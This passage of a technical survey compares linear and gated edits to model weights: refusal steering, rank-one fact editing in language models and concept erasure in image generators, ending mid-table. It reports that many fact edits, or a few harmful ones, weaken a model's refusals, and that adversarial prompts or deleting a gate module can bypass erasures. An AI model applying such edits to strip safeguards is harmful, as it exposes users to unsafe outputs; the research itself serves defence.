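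On Llama, the share of responses to harmful requests that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. Among those responses, the share with unsafe content rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Unsafe alternatives therefore rose from about 2% to about 13% of all responses to harmful requests. This damage occurs when the gate works as intended, so a more accurate gate wouldn't prevent it. The experiment also used a second vector and changing strengths, so it doesn't test the gate's form alone.

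Gated edits can also preserve refusal when they are trained for another purpose. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* trains gated edits to improve Llama-3.1-8B's performance on question-answering tasks, and keeps them perpendicular to directions associated with refusal. This constraint made the edited model resist more attacks than one with unconstrained edits, while its task accuracy stayed competitive.

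### Changing the push itself

Gates use a nonlinearity to set the strength of an edit, but the edit's direction can also vary with the hidden state. For example, *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) proposes steering based on flows, which move a hidden state along a learned path. Few such methods have been compared directly with a fixed vector on a safety goal.

Sun and colleagues tested one nonlinear method, ODESteer, which moves the hidden state by following a differential equation. On Llama-2-7B, it refused fewer jailbreaks than the two fixed-vector methods, with a similar loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence about nonlinear steering in general, because the test was part of an evaluation of a competing method and covered steering at only one layer. The result is consistent with the toxicity experiment by Simai and colleagues, in which a nonlinear edit did little better than a fixed vector.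 So far, the larger gains have come from making the amount of steering depend on the input.

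## Experiments with rank-one edits of stored facts in language models

Editing a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, is narrower than steering, which changes how a model responds to a whole class of requests. Fact edits are useful for studying functional form because researchers can use a formula to calculate the weight change and predict how much it will disturb the model's outputs on other inputs.

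### A layer as a memory

The last matrix in an MLP, W, turns a vector k of neuron activations into the layer's output v = Wk. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat this matrix as a memory. The key k identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value v encodes what the model recalls about it, such as its location in Seattle. One matrix holds many such pairs.

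"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" investigated where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The researchers added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, then restored the original activity in one part of the model at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by 1.6 points.

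### Writing one fact

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on this view, gives one key k\* a new value v\*. The edit Δ must satisfy Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\*, and should change the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If the columns of K are keys from ordinary text and C = KKᵀ, the total squared change in their outputs is the sum of δᵀCδ over the rows δ of Δ.

This is the minimization behind COAST's weighted steering vector, with C in place of Σ and k\* in place of d. Each row of Δ is therefore a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, and scaling the rows to produce r gives

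Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This matrix has rank one, although the problem allowed any rank. By this measure, no other change to W can write a single fact with less damage, so restricting the edit to rank one adds no damage.

The edit changes the output for another key k by r times p, where p = (kᵀC⁻¹k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*) is the overlap that Hu and colleagues measured in real models.

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, and the key (1, 0) occurs four times as often in ordinary text as (0, 1). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. To change the value at k\* = (2, 1) from (2, 1) to (2, 3), we need r = (0, 2). Since C⁻¹k\* = (0.5, 1) and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* = 2, the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 2).

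| Key | Overlap p | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), edited | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

The edit disturbs the common key (1, 0) less than the rare key (0, 1). Without weighting by C, the overlaps for these two keys would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the total squared disturbance would be 2.72 instead of 2.

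ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text and averages k\* over 50 short random passages that end with the subject's name. It uses gradient descent to search for an output v\* that makes the new answer likely without changing how the model completes "[subject] is a".

### How precise a single edit is

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The table gives results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gave the old answer a higher probability for similar subjects, for which the old answer is still correct.

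| Edit | Original wording | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, small changes only | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |

On GPT-2 XL, the share of neighboring facts preserved fell from 78.1% to 75.4% with ROME, so a single rank-one edit is fairly precise. Fine-tuning a layer does much more damage, even though it can produce any rank-one change to that layer's matrix, so the extra damage comes from how it searches for the edit.

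The neighbor test can't detect damage to other facts about the edited subject. ROME takes the key from the end of the subject's name, usually before the sentence has indicated which property it is about, so the new value affects almost everything the model writes about that subject. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL also wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

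### Many facts at once

MEMIT, by some of the same researchers, writes a batch of facts together. If the columns of K₁ are their keys and the columns of R are the changes needed, the edit, as Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AlphaEdit*, is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The rank of MEMIT's edit can be as high as the number of facts. MEMIT balances storing the new facts against preserving the outputs for old keys, so it does not require an exact write. For a single fact, the formula is ROME's with the denominator changed to 1 + k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. In the example above, MEMIT would make two thirds of the intended change and shift the other keys' outputs by two thirds as much as ROME would.

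MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, usually layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B. It makes a fifth of the needed change at layer 4, a quarter of what remains at layer 5, and so on until it makes the rest at layer 8.

### What happened when researchers repeated the edits

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied edits one after another to each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tracked the effects on earlier edits, neighboring facts and four language tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection.

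With ROME, performance declined slowly at first. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly lost most of the edited facts and failed at every task. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted about 1,400 edits and lost about a third as many of its earlier edits as with ROME.

Particular edits caused the sudden collapses under ROME, destroying the model even when applied first. On average, these "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The main cause was a programming error, though Gupta and colleagues had called the edits a fundamental limitation of ROME. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) both found that the code mixed two versions of the key, one averaged over passages and one not.

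With consistent keys, the denominator k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is safely positive, but inconsistent keys can bring it close to zero and make the edit much larger. In the example, using (2, 1) for one key and (2, −0.9) for the other reduces the denominator from 2 to 0.1, which makes the edit 20 times as large. The worst collapse with the original code raised perplexity to about 26,000, while the highest perplexity on the same model with consistent keys was 71. The most dramatic evidence against rank-one edits was therefore mostly the result of a bug, although the gradual decline still needed an explanation.

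### Confining edits to the null space

Where MEMIT penalizes changes to old knowledge, AlphaEdit uses the null-space projection described earlier. Fang and colleagues compute this projection, P, from the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. For a single first edit, their formula simplifies to

Δ = r (Pk\*)ᵀ / (1 + k\*ᵀPk\*)

This is still a rank-one edit that writes along r. Only the direction it reads has changed, from C⁻¹k\* to Pk\*. In later edits, AlphaEdit also penalizes changes at the keys of facts it has already edited.

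Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They report that AlphaEdit preserved performance on six general tasks through 3,000 edits, while performance under the other methods approached zero after 2,000. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to 10,000 edits. *SAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same methods as part of a study of safety. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact.

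| Method and number of edits | Original wording | Paraphrases | Neighboring facts kept | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | Fang and colleagues |
| MEMIT, 2,000 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% | Suresh and Hariharan |
| MEMIT, 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.3% | 76.7% | Wang and colleagues |
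| AlphaEdit, 2,000 | 99.0% | 86.9% | 60.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% | Suresh and Hariharan |

Each score compares two answers, so a broken model scores about 50%. AlphaEdit's results replicate well, but its lead over MEMIT does not. In tests by Wang and colleagues, MEMIT scored 16 points higher on neighboring facts. Even at 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit loses 20 points or more on neighboring facts, although in theory its edits should leave preserved knowledge unchanged. The leakage described earlier probably explains part of this loss.

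Suresh and Hariharan saw the collapse by 5,000 edits in all four models they tested. But GPT-J scored 97.8% again at 10,000 edits, and they couldn't tell whether the recovery was real. On Llama-3-8B, the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, a normalization step follows the MLP, so the layer's contribution to the hidden state no longer changes linearly with the edit.

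In their BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues made edits one at a time, which is harder, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 0% after 5,000 CounterFact edits, while MEMIT scored 87.1%. On GPT-J after 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit scored 82.6% and MEMIT scored 27.2%. AlphaEdit's null-space constraint therefore has no consistent advantage over MEMIT's softer penalty.

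### Accumulation, weight growth and overlapping keys

Repeated editing increases the norm of the edited matrix. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found this increase under all four methods tested, while the other layers stayed the same. According to *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), thousands of edits to Llama-3-8B increased the norm more than tenfold with MEMIT but only doubled it with AlphaEdit. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth of the squared norm for basic rank-one edits without the weighting by C.

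Norm growth alone is a poor predictor of collapse, since AlphaEdit broke Llama-3-8B in other experiments despite its much smaller growth. A stable norm also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its knowledge. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) keeps the norm fixed by multiplying the matrix by rotations or reflections instead of adding to it, but a badly chosen rotation could still send every key to the wrong value.

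Overlap between edits helps explain both the growth and the damage. The squared norm of a sum of edits equals the sum of their squared norms plus twice the sum of their pairwise inner products. For rank-one edits abᵀ and cdᵀ, the inner product is (aᵀc)(bᵀd), so they reinforce each other only if both their write directions (a and c) and their read directions (b and d) overlap. The sum of 2,000 edits of norm 1 has norm about 45 if they are all perpendicular and 2,000 if they are all identical.

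Adding the keys of earlier edits to C can reduce the overlap, because each new edit then avoids them. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes the total weight change smaller if successive edits never point in opposing directions. They also tested keys that overlap more, by reading each key at the last token of the prompt. That token is often a common word such as "is", so many facts have similar keys. The table shows edit success followed by the MMLU score on Llama-3-8B.

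| Key read at | Earlier edits protected | After 300 edits | After 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of subject | Yes | 96.8 / 60.1 | 95.6 / 59.8 |
| End of subject | No | 79.7 / 57.0 | 0.0 / 10.0 |
| End of prompt | Yes | 54.7 / 49.5 | 0.0 / 10.0 |
| End of prompt | No | 26.3 / 46.7 | 0.0 / 10.0 |

The first two rows have the same number and form of edits, but only one model collapses, so accumulating edits doesn't by itself cause collapse at this scale. Overlap is the likelier cause. The lower rows are weaker evidence, because Meng and colleagues found that even a single edit works less well away from the subject's last token.

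Making each edit smaller worked less well than avoiding overlap. When Liu and colleagues doubled the penalty on disturbing old knowledge or deleted the smallest entries of each update, the weights grew somewhat less, but edits succeeded less often.

BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty inside the null-space method and recomputes the null space every 1,000 edits to include facts already edited. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new fact as its top answer for 73.2% of the edits and still scored 57.4 on MMLU. Removing either change led to complete collapse by 5,000 edits. Better-constrained edits of the same basic form can therefore avoid the collapse, but they still do damage, since the share of neighboring facts the model answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 10.2%.

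Other remedies also keep the additive form. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the matrix's strongest singular directions and tests this with up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that several methods designed for long sequences of edits share a normalization step.

### Fact edits can weaken refusals

The edits described so far were unrelated to safety, but Wang and colleagues found that such edits can still make a model less safe. They edited safety-trained Llama and Qwen models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and NSE, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful questions. The table shows this rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after harmless CounterFact edits. Before editing, the rate was 12.3%.

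| Method | 500 edits | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 16.4% |
| MEMIT | 12.4% | 12.4% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 12.3% | 14.0% | 21.0% | 17.9% |
| SAME | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The effect is modest, appears only after many edits, and is largest for AlphaEdit, which protects facts from Wikipedia but not the keys that harmful requests produce. Suresh and Hariharan likewise found that Llama-3-8B's score on XSTest, which covers both necessary and unnecessary refusals, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

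Harmful edits weakened refusals much faster. When 50 of 1,000 edits taught Llama to agree with harmful requests, its rate of unsafe answers rose to 45.0% with AlphaEdit, 28.7% with NSE and 25.9% with MEMIT.

SAME, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, expands the set of protected keys to include harmful questions that the model already answers safely. It also learns a safety direction d by comparing hidden states for the same harmful questions under an instruction to answer and an instruction to refuse. For a single fact, the edit writes r + (β/2)d instead of r, where β is a setting, so the edit still has rank one. SAME also favors d when choosing v\*.

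With 50 harmful edits in 1,000, SAME reduced the rate of unsafe answers to 21.1%. In a test with 200 harmful edits, the rate was 54.1% with AlphaEdit, 42.0% with SAME's protected keys but no safety direction, and 31.7% with the full method. The protected keys and the safety direction both seem to help, and neither makes the form of the edit more complex.

SAME's protection comes with more damage to neighboring facts. After 2,500 harmless edits, Llama kept 66.8% of them with SAME and 74.3% with MEMIT. Wang and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal.

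### From facts to unwanted behavior

Researchers have also applied these methods to moral judgments and refusals. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to change moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, taking the key from the end of the phrase that describes an action. In the test by Sun and colleagues described earlier, AlphaEdit barely increased refusals when applied to one layer.

Rank-one edits that work on facts may not work for removing harmful behavior. A fact has a named subject with a fairly distinctive key, but a behavior such as helping with fraud has no single subject. An editor must therefore write a refusal at many keys or find one key that harmful requests share. Many separate edits risk the interference described above. A single edit at a shared key avoids that interference, but it also causes refusals on any harmless request whose key overlaps strongly with the shared one.

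## Experiments comparing linear and gated concept erasure in image models

Many of the things developers want to remove from image generators, such as cartoon characters, painters and actors, have names, which makes them good targets for formula-based edits. The prompt influences the image through a small set of matrices, which are an obvious place to make these edits.

### How a prompt reaches the picture

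A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes part of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors e₁, …, e_m, one per token. The denoising network reads these vectors in its cross-attention layers. If z is the vector for one patch of the picture, the layer computes (apart from scaling and a final output matrix)

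Σᵢ aᵢ W_V eᵢ, where a = softmax of the scores (W_K eᵢ)ᵀ(W_Q z)

The vectors W_K eᵢ are the keys and W_V eᵢ are the values. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so each patch receives a weighted average of the values. The keys mostly control the layout of the picture, and the values mostly control what appears in it.

The prompt influences the picture only through these keys and values, so most erasure methods edit W_K, W_V or both. The token vectors stay the same at every denoising step, so an editor can compute a weight change from text alone. To erase Snoopy, for example, the editor changes the matrices so that the vector for "Snoopy" produces roughly the same output as the vector for "dog" did before the edit.

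Nearly all the experiments below use Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model whose text encoder gives each token 768 numbers. Researchers usually measure removal with the CLIP score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a picture matches a text. A lower score for the target means better removal. For celebrities, they count how often a face recognition program recognizes the person. To measure damage, they compare pictures of retained concepts before and after the edit using FID or KID, two distances between sets of pictures, where zero means no change. These distances count every change as damage, even if the new picture is just as good. This favors gated edits, because a closed gate leaves the picture exactly as it was.

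Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, tested which matrices to edit. They erased Van Gogh's style with the same linear method each time and measured how much pictures in four other painters' styles changed.

| Matrices edited | CLIP score for Van Gogh | Average FID for four other painters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75 | – |
| Keys | 27.67 | 37.2 |
| Keys and values | 26.24 | 42.0 |
| Values | 26.29 | 29.4 |

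Editing the keys as well as the values raised the damage by over 40% and removed almost nothing extra.

### A theorem against linear edits

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* that these edits may be unable to preserve a wide range of non-target concepts because of their linear form. Changing a key or value matrix by ΔW adds ΔW E to its output, where the columns of E are the token vectors. This addition is linear in E regardless of the rank of ΔW or how the editor found it.

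Their first theorem bounds the change in a cross-attention layer's output. For inputs of limited size, the change is at most the sum over attention heads of

C₁‖ΔW_K E‖ + C₂‖ΔW_V E‖

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the original weights and the limits on the inputs. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Erasing a target requires a large ΔW E for the target's prompts, while a small ΔW E for retained prompts guarantees that the layer's output barely changes.

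The second theorem calculates how large ΔW E is on average for retained prompts. It assumes that their token vectors come from a mixture of R bell-shaped clusters. Cluster r has weight π_r and the same variance σ_r² in every direction, and the columns of μ_r are the cluster's average vectors at each token position. Then

average of ‖ΔW E‖² = C₃‖ΔW‖² + Σ π_r‖ΔW μ_r‖², with C₃ = m Σ π_r σ_r²

The proof includes a factor of m, the number of tokens, that the main text omits. An editor can make the second term zero by choosing a ΔW that maps the cluster averages to zero. The first term remains and grows with the size of the edit.

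These theorems don't prove that linear edits must do damage. The first gives only an upper limit on the change in the layer's output, so the actual change could be very small even when the limit is high. The second depends heavily on the assumption of equal variance in every direction. Without it, the average squared change in output for one token vector e is the trace of ΔW S ΔWᵀ, where S is the average of eeᵀ. An edit that acts only on directions that retained prompts rarely use then changes the output for those prompts very little on average. Null-space methods depend on such directions, which the equal-variance assumption rules out.

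Even with equal variance, the damage from erasing one concept is small. Suppose all token vectors have about the same length and the retained ones point in random directions in 768 dimensions. The smallest edit that shifts the target vector c by r is rcᵀ/|c|². On average, the squared shift of a retained vector is 1/768 of the target's, so a typical retained vector moves about 4% as far as the target. With 100 perpendicular targets, it moves about 36% as far. The theorem is therefore a better argument against erasing many concepts at once than against erasing one.

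### Concept Pinpoint Eraser and its gate

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE), which adds ΔW E f(E) instead of ΔW E. If f is zero for every retained cluster, both terms of the second theorem vanish. They concede that a perfect f is unobtainable. The function also can't treat each token separately, because "Bill" appears both in "Bill Clinton", which they erase, and in "Bill Murray", which they keep.

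Their gate therefore compares the tokens with one another:

f(E) = A·S(vᵀEA), where A = softmax((U₁E)ᵀ(U₂E)/√m)

The matrix A mixes information across the tokens of the prompt. S is a diagonal matrix with one gate value between zero and one for each token. U₁ and U₂ are small trained matrices and v is a vector. All the cross-attention layers share these three. The update ΔW has rank one for each celebrity or painter. When CPE erases several targets, each token receives only the update with the largest gate value.

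Training has three parts. The erasing loss pulls the target's keys and values toward those of a stand-in such as "a person". The anchoring loss penalizes any output of the gated module on retained concepts. For each target celebrity, these were 50 similar celebrities and 100 phrases meaning roughly "celebrities". Adversarial training searches for changes to the target's token vectors that bring the target back, then trains the module to block them.

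One experiment erased 50 celebrities, and another erased the styles of 100 artists. The table shows how often a face recognition program identified the person in the picture. ESD-x fine-tunes the cross-attention layers to steer away from the target. UCE computes the weight change with a formula, and MACE trains a LoRA for each target and merges them. All three edits are linear in the cross-attention layers.

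| Method | Erased celebrities | Other celebrities | Celebrities after erasing 100 artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| ESD-x | 7.3% | 10.4% | 81.4% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 34.4% | 3.7% |
| MACE | 3.3% | 84.6% | 10.8% |
| CPE | 0.4% | 88.3% | 89.8% |

Erasing artists with UCE or MACE made most celebrities unrecognizable (last column), but this is weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears, because the concepts MACE protected in that experiment were artists' styles and ordinary captions, not celebrities. ESD-x, which is also linear, removed the styles about as well as CPE and left 81.4% of the celebrity pictures recognizable, although it ruined most of the other artists' styles. Linear edits can evidently damage very different concepts depending on how researchers compute them.

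In the third test, on nudity, Lee and colleagues used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce offensive pictures without asking for them. A detector found 743 exposed body parts, counting feet and armpits, in the unedited model's pictures. Erasing only the word "nudity" reduced this to 65 with CPE, 182 with UCE, and 89 with RECE, which repeats UCE's formula against inputs that bring the concept back. Pictures from CPE also matched ordinary captions slightly better, with a CLIP score of 31.3 compared with 30.9 for UCE and 31.0 for RECE.

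### What the gate contributes

CPE differs from its competitors in its gate, its anchoring loss and its adversarial training, so these results alone can't establish that linearity was the problem. Lee and colleagues also tested CPE with each part removed in turn, in the experiment with 50 celebrities. In the version without a gate, they trained only the rank-one updates and kept the anchoring loss and the adversarial training.

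| Version of CPE | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized | Change in artists' styles (KID × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.4% | 88.3% | 0.01 |
| No gate | 9.8% | 84.0% | 1.83 |
| No anchoring loss | 0.1% | 72.5% | 0.12 |
| No adversarial training | 2.2% | 88.3% | 0.01 |

Without the gate, the edit removed less of the target and did more damage, so the difference in damage would probably be larger at equal removal. Artists' styles changed far more than in any other version, but recognition of other celebrities fell only 4 points, compared with 16 points without the anchoring loss. The gate seems mainly to protect concepts far from the target, for which it stays closed, while the anchoring loss protects the target's neighbors.

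This ablation probably overstates how much worse linear edits are. CPE trains each update separately, and without gates all 50 updates apply to every prompt. Someone designing a linear edit would compute the updates together or merge them carefully. MACE merges them carefully, and in the same experiment it removed the targets better than ungated CPE (3.3% recognized), kept slightly more of the other celebrities and changed styles much less (0.47).

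The choice of retained examples, or anchors, affected recognition of the other celebrities more than the gate did. With the gate in place, recognition was 88.3% when the anchors were similar celebrities and related phrases, 83.5% with the phrases alone, and 81.6% with ordinary photo captions. Raising the weight on the anchoring loss tenfold increased recognition to 89.7%, while the erased celebrities remained recognizable in only 1.6% of pictures.

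When Lee and colleagues raised the rank of each update from 1 to 16, recognition of other celebrities stayed between 87.7% and 89.1%, with no trend. They take this as a sign that very few directions separate a celebrity from "a person". A rank-1 gate also did nearly as well as a rank-128 gate.

The gate made erasure harder to circumvent only when combined with adversarial training. Without adversarial training, an attack that searches for prompts that bring nudity back succeeded 82.4% of the time against the gated module and 79.6% against the ungated one. With adversarial training, it succeeded 30.3% of the time against the gated module and 52.8% against the ungated one. A gate trained on a few examples probably stays closed when an attacker disguises the target concept, and adversarial training trains it to open for some of those disguises.

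### Least squares and its leftover error

UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, resembles MEMIT's formula for facts. Let the columns of C₁ be the vectors of the targets, C\* those of their replacements and C₀ those of the retained concepts. UCE chooses the change Δ that minimizes

α‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC\*‖² + β‖ΔC₀‖²

where the first term measures failed removal and the second measures damage. With a small penalty λ on the size of Δ, the solution is

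Δ = αW(C\* − C₁)C₁ᵀ(αC₁C₁ᵀ + βC₀C₀ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

UCE's damage term is exactly zero if every target vector is perpendicular to every retained one. Li and colleagues argue that the term always stays above some positive number, so UCE can never fully preserve the retained concepts, but their proof overlooks this case. In practice, some error is normal because the names of similar things have overlapping vectors.

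The size of the error depends largely on λ. For one target and one retained concept, with unit vectors, a cosine of 0.8, and α = β = 1, setting λ = 0.1 moves the target by 81% of the intended shift and the retained concept by 14%. With λ = 0.01, these figures become 97% and 2%, and the edit becomes exact as λ approaches zero. The error is unavoidable only when the target lies in the span of the retained vectors, and 100 targets plus 100 retained celebrities make only 200 vectors in 768 dimensions.

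### Fewer protected concepts, less damage

Li and colleagues' method, SPEED, removes the damage term by applying AlphaEdit's null-space projection P to image models. It replaces Δ with ΔP, so that ΔPC₀ = 0, and minimizes the removal error plus ‖ΔP‖².

Li and colleagues show that plain null-space editing preserved other concepts well when the list of concepts to retain was short, but progressively worse as the list grew. As with facts, a long list leaves no direction that can be edited without affecting at least one retained concept. In their experiments on painters, the list contained 1,734 artists, more than enough to span all 768 dimensions.

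To solve this, they first compute the edit that would erase the target with no protection for other concepts, then protect only the retained concepts that this edit would shift more than average. Concepts that the edit would hardly change don't need protection, and protecting them would use up directions. Next, they add variants of the remaining concepts by moving each vector in the direction that changes W's output least, so that the variants stay close in meaning. Finally, they require exact preservation of two fixed inputs, the marker at the start of every prompt and the empty prompt.

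The table shows what each step added when they erased Van Gogh.

| Version | CLIP score for Van Gogh | Average FID for four other painters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain null-space edit | 27.20 | 50.4 |
| With the two fixed inputs preserved | 27.20 | 48.2 |
| With the shortened list as well | 26.68 | 38.0 |
| With random variants added | 26.30 | 32.6 |
| With meaning-preserving variants instead | 26.29 | 29.4 |

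Damage fell by 42% from the first row to the last, and removal improved. Every version makes a linear change to the same value matrices, so the extra damage in the first row came from a poor choice of what to protect. The plain version damaged the other painters more than UCE did (44.5), although it removed more of Van Gogh.

### Comparing forms at equal removal

Li and colleagues also tested SPM, which trains a rank-one LoRA for each target and adds a gate when the model runs. The gate scales the LoRA up or down according to how closely the prompt resembles the target. Switching this scaling off leaves the same trained adapter permanently on, so the comparison changes almost nothing except the gate. When the researchers erased Snoopy, four of the edits reached nearly the same level of removal:

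| Edit | CLIP score for Snoopy | Average FID for four other characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.51 | – |
| SPM without its gate | 23.72 | 38.6 |
| SPM with its gate | 23.72 | 28.5 |
| UCE | 23.19 | 25.4 |
| SPEED | 23.50 | 21.7 |

The gate reduced the SPM adapter's collateral damage by about a quarter without weakening removal. However, two ungated linear edits did less damage than the gated adapter, so the gate in SPM compensated for a poor linear edit, and using a better linear edit reduced damage more.

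In a survey, 30 people judged that SPEED had erased the characters in 98.5% of votes, compared with 98.8% for RECE, even though SPEED's CLIP score was higher (about 23.5, versus 18.4 for RECE). Lower scores mostly reflected pictures with no subject left in them.

The differences grew with the number of targets. Each cell in the next table shows how often the face recognition program identified the erased celebrities, followed by how often it identified 100 others. The second figure was 89.7% for the unedited model.

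| Edit | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM without its gate | 0.0% / 5.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| SPM with its gate | 0.0% / 51.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| UCE | 0.2% / 71.2% | 0.0% / 31.9% | 0.0% / 20.9% |
| MACE | 1.6% / 87.7% | 3.4% / 84.3% | 4.8% / 80.2% |
| SPEED | 1.8% / 89.1% | 3.5% / 88.5% | 5.9% / 85.5% |

When 10 celebrities were erased, SPM's gate preserved nearly half of the others. When 50 were erased, pictures of celebrities turned to noise with or without the gate, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 26.5 to 26.3 with the gate, compared with 16.2 without it. Prompts that name a celebrity probably resemble several of the 50 targets enough to open many gates at once, while prompts about dogs or motorcycles open none. In CPE's ablation, the gate also protected distant concepts most.

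SPEED preserved nearly all the other celebrities without a gate, and computed the edit for 100 targets in five seconds. The test favors SPEED, because the 100 celebrities used to measure preservation were the same ones the researchers had listed for it to protect. It is less clear how well SPEED would preserve celebrities who weren't on that list.

Results for CPE and SPEED can be compared cautiously, because both groups erased the same 50 celebrities and tested almost the same 100 others with the same prompts. They used different sampling settings, but their figures for MACE agree to within half a point. CPE left 0.4% of the erased celebrities recognizable and lowered recognition of the others by 2.6 points. SPEED left 3.5% and lowered it by 1.2 points. Unlike SPEED, CPE didn't have the complete list of test celebrities, though some were among its anchors, such as Keanu Reeves when it erased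 Hugh Jackman. The gated edit (CPE) thus removed slightly more and the linear edit (SPEED) did slightly less damage, but these differences are much smaller than those between CPE and UCE.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly on nudity, with a version of SPEED that, like RECE, repeats its formula against inputs that restore the concept:

| Method | Ordinary prompts that still produced nudity | CLIP score on ordinary captions | FID on ordinary captions | Time to edit |
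|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPE | 7% | 26.3 | 48.2 | 500 seconds |
| SPEED with adversarial editing | 10% | 26.0 | 39.5 | 4.5 seconds |

Both methods blocked at least 99% of the attacks in two sets of ready-made adversarial prompts. On ordinary captions, CPE's images matched the text slightly better than the other method's but changed more, so which edit did less damage depends on the measure.

The form also matters to anyone who releases a model's weights. An editor can add a linear change to the original matrix, and nobody can separate the two without a copy of the old weights. But CPE's gate has to remain a separate module. As Li and colleagues point out, an attacker with access to the model can exploit that module to bypass the erasure, most simply by deleting it.

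### Changing the direction behind a fixed gate

CPE's ablation and the two versions of SPM changed the gate and left the rest of the edit in place. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, did the opposite. They started from AdaVD, an earlier method that edits value vectors while the model runs. If t is the value vector recorded for the target and v is one from the current prompt, AdaVD computes

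v − g·(tᵀv / tᵀt)·t

where the gate g is a steep S-shaped function of the cosine between t and v. With g at one, this is projection along t. The trouble is that the recorded vector for Bruce Lee contains whatever all faces have in common as well as what distinguishes this one.

Their method, CARE, keeps the gate and replaces t in the subtraction with

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

The rows of B are the value vectors of M retained concepts (usually six), and γ is a setting. As in covariance-weighted steering, the inverse shrinks the components of t along directions that the retained concepts use heavily. When γ is very large, the direction is the same as AdaVD's.

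Suppose values have two coordinates, the first for faces in general and the second for the specific face being erased. Let the target be t = (1, 1), let BᵀB/M be diagonal with entries 0.8 and 0, and let γ = 0.2. Then d = (1, 5). With the gate fully open, AdaVD changes the retained value (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), while CARE changes it only to (0.96, −0.19). AdaVD removes the target completely, but CARE leaves (0.77, −0.15), which is mostly a generic face.

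In the most closely matched test, Upman and colleagues ran both methods with the same prompts and seed.

| Direction removed | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Tom Cruise, FID | Melania Trump, CLIP score | Anne Hathaway, FID |
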